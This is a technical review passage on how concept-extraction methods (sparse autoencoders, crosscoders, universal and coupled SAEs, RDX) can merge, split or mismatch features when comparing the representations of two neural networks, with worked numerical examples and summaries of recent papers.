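Splitting has a similar cost. Suppose that a feature appears in a share p of all patches, and that one dictionary has a single concept for it. The other dictionary has several, and the largest covers a fraction f of the patches that show the feature. If all coefficients are 1 or 0, the best match is

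$$
\sqrt{\frac{f\,(1-p)}{1-fp}}
$$

For example, if tails appear in a tenth of patches and the second dictionary splits them equally into left-pointing and right-pointing concepts, the score is 0.69. With ten equal parts, it is 0.30. Splitting a rare feature into m equal parts lowers the score about as much as merging m independent features.

Merging can also hide a difference between models. Suppose the second model encodes the snout but not the ears, and the two features correlate at r = 0.8. If the first model's dictionary has a separate concept for each, the snout concept scores 1 and the ears concept scores 0.80, because the snout is a proxy for the ears. If the dictionary merges them, the single concept scores 0.95, and the analyst has no reason to suspect that the second model is missing a feature.

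### Why factorizations merge features

The simplest cause of merging is a shortage of concepts, combined with features that occur together. Suppose the ears and the snout each have variance 1, have correlation r, and produce activation patterns of equal length at right angles to each other. A single merged concept then captures a share (1 + r)/2 of their joint variance, which is 90 per cent for r = 0.8. Giving each its own concept would reduce the squared error by only 1 − r, or 0.2. A factorization limited to ten concepts therefore achieves a lower error if it uses the extra concept for any unrelated feature with a variance above 0.2.

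The share (1 + r)/2 is also the square of the matching score between the merged concept and either feature. Merging therefore lowers the score least for the pairs that can be merged with the least loss, as long as the images stay the same. But an analyst worried about proxies may extract concepts from ordinary photographs and then compute the score on photographs where ears and snout vary independently. RSVC keeps the concept directions fixed when it moves to new images, so the concept stays merged. Removing the correlation between the features then makes the distortion from merging worse, and the score for two models that encode both features falls from 0.95 to 0.71.

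Merging can occur even with enough concepts, because more than one factorization may fit. In the four photographs used earlier to introduce A ≈ UW, one showed only a tail. Without that photograph, the remaining activations (wing only, both, neither) have two exact factorizations:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&3\\1&3&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}
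=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

The factorization in the middle has a tail concept and a wing concept. The one on the right has a concept for tail and wing together, and a wing concept that is inactive whenever the tail is visible. The two wing columns, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), have a correlation of 0.5, so two copies of the same network could get a matching score of 0.5 for the wing. Putting back the photograph of the tail alone rules out the merged version and leaves the tail–wing factorization as the only one with two non-negative concepts, apart from scaling and order.

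For ViTs, where RSVC lets concept directions contain negative numbers, even that photograph is not enough. Changing the tail direction from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 1.5, −1.5) and the wing coefficients from (0, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1.5, 0) still reproduces all four photographs exactly. The wing concept is now active in a photograph that shows only a tail, and its correlation with the original wing concept is 0.69. Real data have many more rows, but additional rows help only if some of them show one feature without the other.

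When a patch contains two features, averaging over image positions removes the rows that show only one of them. Suppose a ResNet layer has four positions for a patch, and the ears activate one and the snout another. Before averaging, the two patterns are in separate rows, and a factorization can easily distinguish them. RSVC averages the four positions into one row, which contains a quarter of each pattern. The class token that RSVC uses for ViTs also gives one row per patch. Smaller patches would help, but the ears and snout of a dog photographed from a distance will still fall in the same patch.

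### Absorption and hedging in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually has thousands of concepts, so a shortage seems less likely. But SAE training also favours solutions with few active concepts, and a merged solution can have fewer than the correct one. In the example above, the merged factorization needs one active concept for the photograph of tail and wing, while the correct one needs two. Both reproduce the activations exactly, so the sparsity criterion favours the merged one.

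Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and show that it arises when one feature implies another. Their main example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a language model. One SAE concept is active for most words that begin with S, but not for the word "short". A separate concept for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "begins with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main concept, but the "short" concept is about five times as active, so the two concepts contribute similar amounts of the "begins with S" direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" concept, switching that concept off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

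An experiment with four artificial features reproduced absorption. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four concepts recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the concept for the more general feature became inactive wherever the specific one was present. Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

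The splitting formula gives the likely effect on a matching score. Suppose tails appear in a tenth of patches, and a fifth of those tails are blue. If one model has a separate "blue tail" concept that has absorbed the blue tails, its general tail concept is inactive for them, and the matching score between that concept and an intact tail concept is 0.88. If the other model's tail concept has also lost a fifth of the tails, but a different fifth, such as brown tails, the score is 0.73. Looking at the top patches for each tail concept wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of them would show tails.

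SAEs with too few concepts have the opposite problem, in that they merge correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the squared error, using the example of an SAE with one concept and two features at right angles. The general feature appears alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with the specific feature in another 10 per cent. If the concept's direction matches the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10, because the SAE reproduces nothing of the specific feature. With the same weights in the encoder and decoder, the error is lowest, at 0.07, when the direction contains 0.3 parts of the specific feature for each part of the general one, so the SAE learns this mixture. If the features instead appear together in 30 per cent of inputs and the general one appears alone in 10 per cent, the best mixture contains nearly equal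 parts of each.

Any correlation between two features can cause hedging, even if neither feature implies the other. In one example with a weak positive correlation, a strong sparsity penalty prevented it. When the features were negatively correlated, the concept included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't prevent hedging. SAEs with a concept for each feature recovered both despite the correlation. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with between 128 and 65,536 concepts, hedging decreased as the number of concepts grew but never reached zero.

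Making an SAE wider therefore tends to reduce hedging and increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs require nested subsets of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activations. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner subsets are small. Chanin and colleagues improved results on several benchmarks by giving the inner subsets less weight in training, but they don't expect this to remove both problems. RSVC's factorization has ten concepts, minimizes squared error and has no sparsity penalty, so by the same reasoning it should be more prone to hedging than to absorption.

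### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start can produce different concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the concepts one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a concept as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 concepts for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of their 131,000 concepts for Llama 3 8B.

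Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the concepts in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of coefficients were more stable than those that kept a fixed number of concepts active. Many of the unshared concepts had clear interpretations, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss function's many local minima.

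In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision models. They measured stability by pairing the concepts from two runs to give the highest average cosine similarity. For SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, this average was about 0.5. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a change of seed and the rest are new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept had rotated by 60 degrees, which would be worse for a matching score because no concept would have a good match. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

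Older factorization methods, including the semi-non-negative one that RSVC uses for ViTs, were more stable than standard SAEs but reconstructed the activations less accurately at the same sparsity. Fel and colleagues therefore restrict each concept direction to a weighted average of real activation vectors. This made SAEs about as stable as the older methods, and a variant that loosens the restriction slightly was as accurate as a standard SAE. A stable method can still extract the wrong concepts, for example if it merges ears and snout in every run.

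The changes between runs may be less serious than they look. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that the concepts that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable concepts contribute little individually, and together they reflect a low-dimensional structure that also recurs, but that each SAE divides up differently. For example, suppose one run places two concepts along the axes of a plane and another places them at 45 degrees to those axes. If the features are independent and equally variable, each concept's best match has a correlation of only 0.71, although each pair can be computed exactly from the other.

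This instability limits the matching score even when the models are identical. It is probably one reason Cornet and colleagues got only 0.585 for two SAEs of the same CLIP encoder.

### Varying correlations in language-model data

The most direct test of how correlations affect extraction comes from language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar and labelled each with its voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They then repeated some sentences to vary how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing the models, so any effect of the correlation must come from the extraction method and not from what the models had learned.

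For each property, Mueller and colleagues found the SAE concept that correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations. This score works like one that matches concepts between two models, except that known properties replace the second model's concepts. The score for SpADE, an SAE variant that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged, stayed steady until the two properties had a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, then declined. Linear classifiers trained on the labels also stayed steady up to 0.5, and scored higher than every SAE up to about 0.9. Another SAE variant, trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences, stayed steady even when the properties were perfectly correlated.

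All the SAEs scored well below 1, mainly because they split properties rather than merged them. Most concepts predicted only one property, but each property was spread over many concepts. A classifier for a property generally kept improving until it used about ten concepts. By the formula above, splitting a feature into ten equal parts can reduce a matching score to about 0.3.

This seems to conflict with the results on hedging, but the SAEs here had many more concepts than the four properties that the researchers varied, so a shortage was unlikely. RSVC has only ten concepts for everything that varies among photographs of a class. The results suggest that splitting is the greater concern for large SAE dictionaries, and merging for small factorizations. The threshold of 0.5 can't be assumed to apply to vision models, because the test used generated sentences with four properties, and sentences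 have no counterpart to patches that contain neighbouring body parts.

Mueller and colleagues also changed one SAE concept at a time and measured the effect on all the properties in the model's final layer. Although the concepts had looked separate, changing one often affected several properties. For one type of SAE in Pythia-70M, the effect on the intended property was on average 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated ones when the training correlation was 0.1, and 0.53 times when it was 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.67, so a higher correlation didn't consistently make the changes less selective. A concept that matches one property cleanly may still be a poor guide to how the model uses that property.

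### Separating superposed features before comparison

Networks can encode more features than they have neurons through superposition, in which each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap. This works because only a few features are present in any one image, so they seldom interfere. Two networks may pack the same features into their neurons in different ways, and the 1/√n penalty then applies to the neurons themselves, even before concept extraction.

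Longon and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Pairs of networks with different random starts arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one network had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. They then trained an SAE on each network and used soft matching to compare the SAE concepts instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 for 32, where both networks encoded nearly all the features. It fell for networks with 8 neurons, possibly because these had few features in common. They used SAEs with random weights to control for SAEs having more units than the networks.

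They found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. With linear regression, the score increased only when one network's SAE concepts were used to predict the other's neurons. Using SAE concepts as predictors also improved predictions of human brain responses to natural images.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the effect can be for other measures. If two networks each encode the same n uncorrelated features in m neurons, using unrelated random directions, their CKA is about m/(m + n), or 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons. RSA has the same limit. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair has fewer neurons.

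Regression has the same problem. When m neurons encode n uncorrelated features of equal variance, a weighted sum of the neurons explains on average m/n of a feature's variance. In the same example, that is a tenth, which gives a regression score of about 0.32. If only a few features, k, are present at a time, a decoder that uses this fact could recover them exactly, provided m is at least roughly k ln(n/k). The regression problem probably affects RSVC less, because RSVC works within one class, where fewer features vary, and because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons.

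Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random directions are a worst case. Networks with similar training may pack their features in similar ways. In the vision models DINO and CLIP, comparing SAE concepts gave higher scores than comparing activations, as expected if superposition lowers the activation scores. But an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, which would also raise the score if the discarded part differs more between models than the rest.

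The theory in both papers assumes that features are uncorrelated. When ears and snout occur together, an SAE may merge them or absorb one into the other. Errors in the new dictionary then distort the comparison, instead of the overlap of features in the neurons. Separating superposed features is still worth trying, but a higher score doesn't show that the separation was correct, because merging ears and snout in both models would also raise the score if r is high.

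### Is the matching score a lower bound?

Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They support their claim that the matching score is a noisy lower bound by showing that the regression score was usually higher, even when both scores used images from the models' training set. One would expect this if the two dictionaries divide the features differently, since a regression can add the ears and the snout together to reproduce a merged concept.

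The bound isn't strict even in this sense. Comparing a model with itself, using the same dictionary twice, makes every matching score 1, but the regression score is the same-model baseline, which can be below 1.

More importantly, the test's standard is the regression score, which can itself be too high. The table gives both scores for the dog example, ignoring noise and the lasso penalty. In every case, the first model encodes ears and snout, and the second model's dictionary has a separate concept for each feature that model encodes.

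| Second model encodes | Concept of the first model | Matching, r = 0 | Regression, r = 0 | Matching, r = 0.8 | Regression, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and snout | Ears and snout merged | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Snout only | Ears and snout merged | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Snout only | Ears | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The matching score is too low when both models encode both features, as Kondapaneni and colleagues expected. But it is too high when the features are correlated and the second model doesn't encode the ears, as it was for the tail and wing models. The matching score is therefore a noisy lower bound only on the regression score.

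The table also shows that the matching score for a merged concept is the same whether or not the second model encodes the ears. The regression score differs clearly between the two cases when ears and snout are independent, but at r = 0.8 the difference is only 0.05, which noise could hide.

Switching from matching to regression therefore replaces one error with another. Regression doesn't use the second model's dictionary, so it avoids any merging, splitting or seed dependence on that side. But the target still comes from the first model's dictionary, so any merging there remains, and the regression can combine weak proxies from all the second model's neurons. A merged target can also make these proxies stronger. If a neuron for dog faces has a correlation of 0.5 with the ears and 0.5 with the snout, and the ears and snout are independent, its correlation with the merged concept is 0.71.

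Running the regression in the other direction can help identify merging. If the second model's dictionary has separate concepts for ears and snout, the analyst can try to predict each from the first model's neurons. Suppose ears and snout are independent. If the first model encodes them separately, both predictions succeed, and the extraction method must have merged them. If its neurons encode only the sum of the two, neither prediction can score above 0.71. A high correlation between ears and snout weakens this test too, because the sum alone then predicts each feature at 0.95.

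This check would be useful for ResNet-50's rugby concept, which combines players' arms with the ball. A factorization into ten concepts could merge the two even if the network encodes them separately. An analyst could label the arms and the ball in each patch, then test whether ResNet-50's neurons predict one when the other is absent.

### What happens with 5, 10, 15 or 20 concepts

Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated their comparison on the first 200 ImageNet classes with 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts per class. As the number of concepts rose, the reconstruction error fell, as expected, but the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. A statement such as "these models differ in 30 concepts" therefore has little meaning without the number of concepts extracted per class.

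The second model's dictionary can't be responsible, since these were regression scores. A larger dictionary may reveal real differences. In the dog example, if the second model lacks the ears and r = 0.8, separating a merged concept with a score of 0.95 gives a snout concept at 1 and an ears concept at 0.80. The average falls from 0.95 to 0.90, even though the models haven't changed. Alternatively, the additional concepts may describe small variations specific to one model or to the sampled photographs, or may be fragments of features that are hard to predict with a weighted sum. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows which features the ImageNet models encode.

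Extraction quality can also differ between models when the number of concepts is the same. With ten concepts each, the reconstruction error in the last layer was 191 for DINO and 656.5 for MAE, two networks with the same architecture. These figures depend on the scale of the activations, so they don't show which dictionary leaves out more of its model's activations. The share of variance that each dictionary explains would be comparable across models, and an analyst could choose the number of concepts for each model to reach the same share. Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes and seeds would also show which differences persist. A difference that appears only with 20 concepts might be real, but it needs other evidence, such as photographs that show the feature on its own.

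## Comparing two models jointly instead of matching separate concepts

A matching score compares two dictionaries that were extracted separately and may divide the same features differently. One alternative is to learn both dictionaries together, so that concept 12 in one model corresponds to concept 12 in the other from the start. Crosscoders, universal sparse autoencoders and the Coupled SAE all do this, but with different losses. Another is to compare distances between images without extracting concepts.

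### Crosscoders: one set of coefficients for both models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for language models. It is an SAE that takes the activations of both models for the same input, a₁ and a₂, and adds their contributions into a single set of coefficients u, known as a shared code. From u it then reconstructs both models' activations:

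$$
u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1E_1+a_2E_2+b),\qquad \hat a_1=uW_1+c_1,\qquad \hat a_2=uW_2+c_2
$$

Here E₁ and E₂ are the encoder weights, b, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each concept has one coefficient but two directions, a row of W₁ and a row of W₂. Training minimizes

$$
\lVert a_1-\hat a_1\rVert^2+\lVert a_2-\hat a_2\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i u^i\bigl(\lVert w_1^i\rVert+\lVert w_2^i\rVert\bigr)
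$$

Because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, training can reduce the penalty for a concept that is useful to only one model by shrinking its direction in the other. The analyst can then sort concepts by relative length, ‖w₁‖/(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖), which is near 0.5 for a shared concept and near 0 or 1 for an exclusive one. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the language model Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, one million concepts fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the original, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had 4,000 to 5,000 concepts, most of which were hard to interpret.

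A crosscoder removes the matching step, and with it the errors that arise when two dictionaries divide features differently. It can still merge features, and its loss favours shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared concept incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive concept. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, shared concepts fill most of it, and an exclusive concept has to cover several unrelated features to be worth including. Merging is therefore worst among the concepts that distinguish the models. In one comparison of language models, exclusive concepts were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

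In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but also produced more false ones. In their standard crosscoder for the language models Llama and Qwen, even the 500 concepts that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative length of only 0.89.

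A shared code can also make different features look like one shared concept. In the earlier example, one model detects tails and the other detects wings. Of the 100 photographs, 45 show both features, 45 show neither and ten show just one. Suppose the crosscoder uses a single concept whose coefficient is the average of the two detectors' outputs. The coefficient is 1 when both features are visible, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when neither is. This concept reproduces both models exactly in 90 photographs and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each model. Its relative length is 0.5, so the analyst would count it as shared.

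Two exclusive concepts would reproduce everything, but they would be active 100 times in total, compared with 55 times for the merged concept. Many crosscoders limit the number of active concepts instead of penalizing their size, and such a limit favours the merged concept.

### Universal sparse autoencoders: encode one model, reconstruct all

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a method for vision models that does not add the encoders' outputs together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same numbered list of concepts. At each training step, the algorithm picks one model i at random, encodes its activations as Uᵢ, and reconstructs the activations of every model j from these coefficients:

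$$
\mathcal L=\sum_j\lVert A_j-U_iW_j\rVert_F
$$

Only one model supplies the coefficients at any step, so each encoder has to produce them without the others. The loss also measures how well one model's concepts predict another model's activations, which directly tests the information claim.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE with 6,144 concepts on the last layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained with captions) and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. The concept coefficients computed from each model's activations predicted the other two models' activations better than a constant would.

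They then used two measures of how widely the models share a concept. Firing entropy compares how often the concept is active in each model. It is 1 if the concept is equally frequent in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts scored 1, and a second group scored around 0.6. A concept that is equally frequent in two models and absent from the third would score 0.63. But entropy doesn't show whether the models respond to the same images. A concept that is active on 100 image patches in each model has an entropy of 1 even if no patch activates it in more than one model.

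The other measure, the co-fire proportion, addresses this by giving the share of a concept's activations in one model that coincide with its activations in all the others. It was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for the ViT, but above 0.5 for roughly the first 100 concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that concepts with more co-fires contributed more to reconstruction, and concluded that the most important concepts are highly universal. Part of this relation comes from how the measures are defined, since a concept that activates more often tends to have both more co-fires and a larger average coefficient.

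Depending on the model, between 23 and 38 per cent of the universal concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their partner in a separately trained SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but their baseline was random vectors, and the low overlap may partly reflect how much SAEs ordinarily vary between random seeds.

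One of the universal concepts shows how co-occurring features can affect this method. In photographs, the concept seems to respond to brown grass. For each model, the researchers also generated an image that activates the concept as strongly as possible. Some of these images contain birds as well as grass, which suggests that animals influence the concept too. Birds and grass often appear together in photographs, so photographs alone would probably not have revealed this influence.

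### Two losses in the Coupled SAE

A universal SAE is trained for translation but not directly for concept consistency, the one-to-one match between the two models' concepts. Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training can achieve translation without consistency. Suppose model 1's encoder learns to use concept 7 for the tail, while model 2's encoder uses concept 12. Training copies the tail direction into row 7 of W₂ to rebuild model 2's activations from model 1's coefficients, and into row 12 of W₁ for the reverse translation. Both translations then work perfectly, even though the encoders use different concepts for the tail. Switching one encoder to the other's concept would temporarily increase the error, so training can get stuck.

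Their Coupled SAE, published in June 2026, has a separate loss for each property. For two models, with u₁ and u₂ the coefficients that their encoders produce for the same image, the losses are

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert u_1W_2-a_2\rVert^2,\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{consistency}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert^2
$$

where 𝔼 is the average over images. Translation is also trained in the opposite direction, and an ordinary reconstruction loss ensures that each model's coefficients describe its own activations. Two optional losses require only that the overall distributions match, so they can use images that have gone through just one of the models.

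### What the InterVenchA benchmark measured

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA to measure the two properties separately. Its main tests develop a classifier or a set of concepts to delete in one model, then apply it to another. In sparse probing, a classifier learns to recognize ImageNet classes from a few of the first model's concepts and is then tested on the same concepts in the second model. Two further tests delete the concepts relevant to one task and check whether this harms that task but not others. Each of the three tests has a version that uses concept directions and counts towards translation, and a version that uses coefficients and counts towards consistency. The translation score also includes the accuracy of the reconstructed activations and how well the second model performs with them.

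The table gives results for DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. Every method in it also trains for reconstruction.

| Method | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation loss | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency loss | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both losses | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Coupled SAE, 1 per cent of images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
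| Crosscoder, shared code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, standalone codes | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Training for one property did little for the other. Training for consistency gave a translation score of 0.140, barely above the 0.137 that separately trained SAEs get. In both cases, the test of the second model's performance is the only one of the five tests with a nonzero score.

The consistency-only result of 0.602 is also hard to interpret, because the same SAEs scored zero on all three tests of whether a model's coefficients are useful within that model. Coefficients that transfer to another model should work at least as well in their own.

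The version with 1 per cent of images paired used the distribution losses on all the images and the two paired losses on that 1 per cent. Its consistency was higher than that of the version with every image paired and no distribution losses. With 0.1 per cent of images paired, translation fell to 0.602 and consistency to 0.544. The distribution losses alone gave 0.143 for translation and 0.000 for consistency, because many wrong pairings of concepts can produce the same overall distributions.

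The crosscoder's consistency fell from 0.794 to 0.000 when each encoder had to produce coefficients on its own. Dhimoila and colleagues conclude that adding the encoders' codes together can hide weak encoders. The high score is partly due to the design, because a shared code gives both models the same coefficients by definition.

But models that share concepts can still produce this zero. Suppose both models detect the tail perfectly, with activations t₁ and t₂ that are always equal. The crosscoder can set the tail coefficient to pt₁ + (1 − p)t₂, and every value of p gives the same result. If training settles on p = 1, model 2's encoder contributes nothing and fails when used alone, even though model 2 encodes the tail as well as model 1 does. The benchmark also pushes low scores lower by setting the two deletion tests to zero whenever sparse probing falls below about 0.1.

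### Do people see the same matches?

Dhimoila and colleagues checked the benchmark against human judgement. Participants viewed the ImageNet images that most strongly activated a concept in one model, then chose the more similar of two image sets from another model. One set belonged to the concept with the same number as the first, and the other to a random concept. Eight people, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials.

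For SAEs trained without alignment, participants chose the same-numbered concept in 51.7 per cent of trials, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. For Coupled SAEs, the figure was 58.6 per cent for concepts that worked well in one model but transferred badly, and 66.5 per cent for concepts that also transferred well. The benchmark results therefore match human judgements to some extent, but participants failed to recognize the match in a third of the trials for the last group, even though those concepts had transferred with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

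The researchers say the study doesn't validate every part of the benchmark or remove other confounds. It can't rule out the effect of co-occurring features. The strongest images for a tail concept and a blue-wing concept would probably both show bluejays from the side, and participants would be right to call the images similar even though the concepts differ.

They also state limits that apply to the method as a whole. It focuses on what models share and does little to describe what is specific to one of them. The tests on real models rely on indirect measures because nobody knows the true concepts. Combining several losses requires tuning, and the experiments cover few architectures and datasets.

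### Paired photographs reward the wrong match

Joint training solves much of the problem of splitting and numbering, but it does not separate features that occur together. The losses can even favor a false match. Suppose that, in the 100 photographs, the tail model and the wing model each use one concept, which has a coefficient of 1 when that model's feature is visible.

If the two models use different concept numbers, the consistency loss averages 0.5 for the tail and 0.5 for the wing, for a total of 1.0. If they use the same number, only the ten photographs that show one feature without the other contribute to the loss, which falls to 0.10. Training for consistency therefore strongly favours giving tail and wing the same number.

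The translation loss barely penalizes combining the wing and tail concepts into one. If we reconstruct the wing model's activations first from its own coefficients and then from the tail model's, and add the two average squared errors, the lowest possible total is 0.0950 with separate concepts and 0.0975 with one shared concept. Even with separate concepts, the tail concept gets a direction in the wing model that is nine-tenths as long as the wing concept's own.

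A theoretical result from Dhimoila and colleagues explains why the two losses share this weakness. If encoders and decoders are linear, and each model's coefficients have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, both losses lead to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neurons in each model that correlate most strongly across the paired images. For the tail and wing models, it would find a correlation of 0.8, the same as the matching score.

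InterVenchA wouldn't detect the false match either, because a classifier that recognizes tails from the shared concept would be right for 90 of the 100 photographs when applied to the wing model. InterVenchA is based on a language-model benchmark that includes a test for spurious correlations. Dhimoila and colleagues tried a vision version of this test with photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. They dropped it because their three models didn't seem to have picked up the correlation, which made the results too noisy to use.

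Universal and Coupled SAEs make it possible to check for a false match, because each model has its own working encoder. An analyst can compare the two models' coefficients for the suspect concept on photographs in which tail and wing vary independently. If the match is false, the correlation between the coefficients would fall from 0.8 to about zero. A crosscoder has only one coefficient for the concept, and switching off one model's activations would not distinguish a false match from a weak encoder.

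### Comparing distances without a dictionary

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, who developed RSVC, have since proposed RDX, a method that looks for differences between models directly. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) argues that separately extracted concepts overlap so much between similar models that real differences are hard to see. RDX instead looks for groups of images that one model places close together and the other does not.

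RDX first computes the distance between every pair of images in each model and converts the distances to ranks. If image j is the third-nearest neighbour of image i in model A, their rank distance is 3. Ranks make the models comparable even if one has much larger activations. RDX then computes the difference

$$
G_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{d^A_{ij}-d^B_{ij}}{\min(d^A_{ij},\,d^B_{ij})}\right)
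$$

where d is the rank distance and γ, usually 0.05 or 0.1, controls how quickly the difference reaches its limit of −1 or 1. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to near neighbours. Suppose two images have rank 1 in model A and 101 in model B, while another two have ranks 500 and 600. Both differ by 100 places, but with γ = 0.1 the first pair gets −1.00 and the second −0.02.

Next, RDX converts each difference to an affinity, exp(−5G), and averages the two values for each pair of images. The affinity is about 148 for a pair that is close only in model A, 1 for a pair the models agree on, and 0.007 for a pair that is close only in model B. RDX then groups the images by these affinities using spectral clustering, which divides a network while cutting few strong links. It discards the group with the lowest average affinity and shows the analyst nine images from each of the others.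 Running the method in the other direction finds groups specific to model B.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on a small network trained to distinguish handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, comparing an early version with 94 per cent accuracy to the final version with 98 per cent. Non-negative matrix factorization with three concepts gave indistinguishable explanations for the two. The networks differed mainly in small coefficients for digits that were difficult for the weaker one, and these differences were not visible in the strongest images for each concept. Clustering each network separately also gave indistinguishable results, and an SAE misleadingly made the weaker network appear to separate the digits better. RDX identified unusually written 3s, 5s and 8s that only the weaker network placed close together.

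The coefficients did contain the difference, so the experiment shows a weakness in how analysts display concepts more than in the coefficients themselves. It is also a poor test of SAEs because the SAE it used had only three concepts instead of the usual thousands.

RDX also recovered differences that the researchers had created. In one case, they described bird photographs by 112 predicted attributes and removed "spotted wing" from one copy of the descriptions. RDX found groups that mixed spotted and unspotted wings in the reduced copy, while factorization gave much the same groups for both copies. RDX scored best on the researchers' own measure, the proportion of image pairs in a group that are closer in one model than in the other, but that measure favours RDX because it uses the same rank distances. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can score equally and focus on different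 things, and they advise against optimizing for the measure.

RDX doesn't use a dictionary, so it avoids errors from merged, split and unstable concepts. It also handles co-occurring features better than an average over all images does, provided the photographs include some exceptions. The 100 photographs form 4,950 pairs, and 450 of these are close together in the tail model but not in the wing model. Each of the 450 includes a photograph that shows only one of the features. These few photographs hardly affect a correlation, but RDX concentrates on them. If tail and wing always appeared together, there would be no such pairs and RDX would find no difference.

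Because RDX depends on distances between whole activation vectors, one strong feature can still hide the others, as it can in CKA. Models that encode the same features can also look different if they give those features different weight. To reduce this second problem, RDX can first apply a linear transformation that maximises one representation's CKA similarity to the other. When the researchers did this for two versions of CLIP, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared from the results, which suggests that both versions could represent the group but gave it different weight. They warn that more than one transformation may fit equally well and lead to different explanations, so users would have to reason about correlations between features.

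RDX doesn't score the similarity of individual concepts, and it can only describe a graded property such as roundness as several separate groups of images. The analyst also has to work out what the images in a group have in common. In photographs of primates, DINO had a group of siamangs (a kind of gibbon) lying on grass and another of various primates behind fencing, while DINOv2 grouped siamangs across many settings. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may be less influenced by background. But the siamangs on grass also share a posture, so DINO's grouping could depend on the grass or the posture. Photographs of siamangs lying on something else, or sitting upright on grass, would help to determine which.

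## Designing a fair test of a similarity measure

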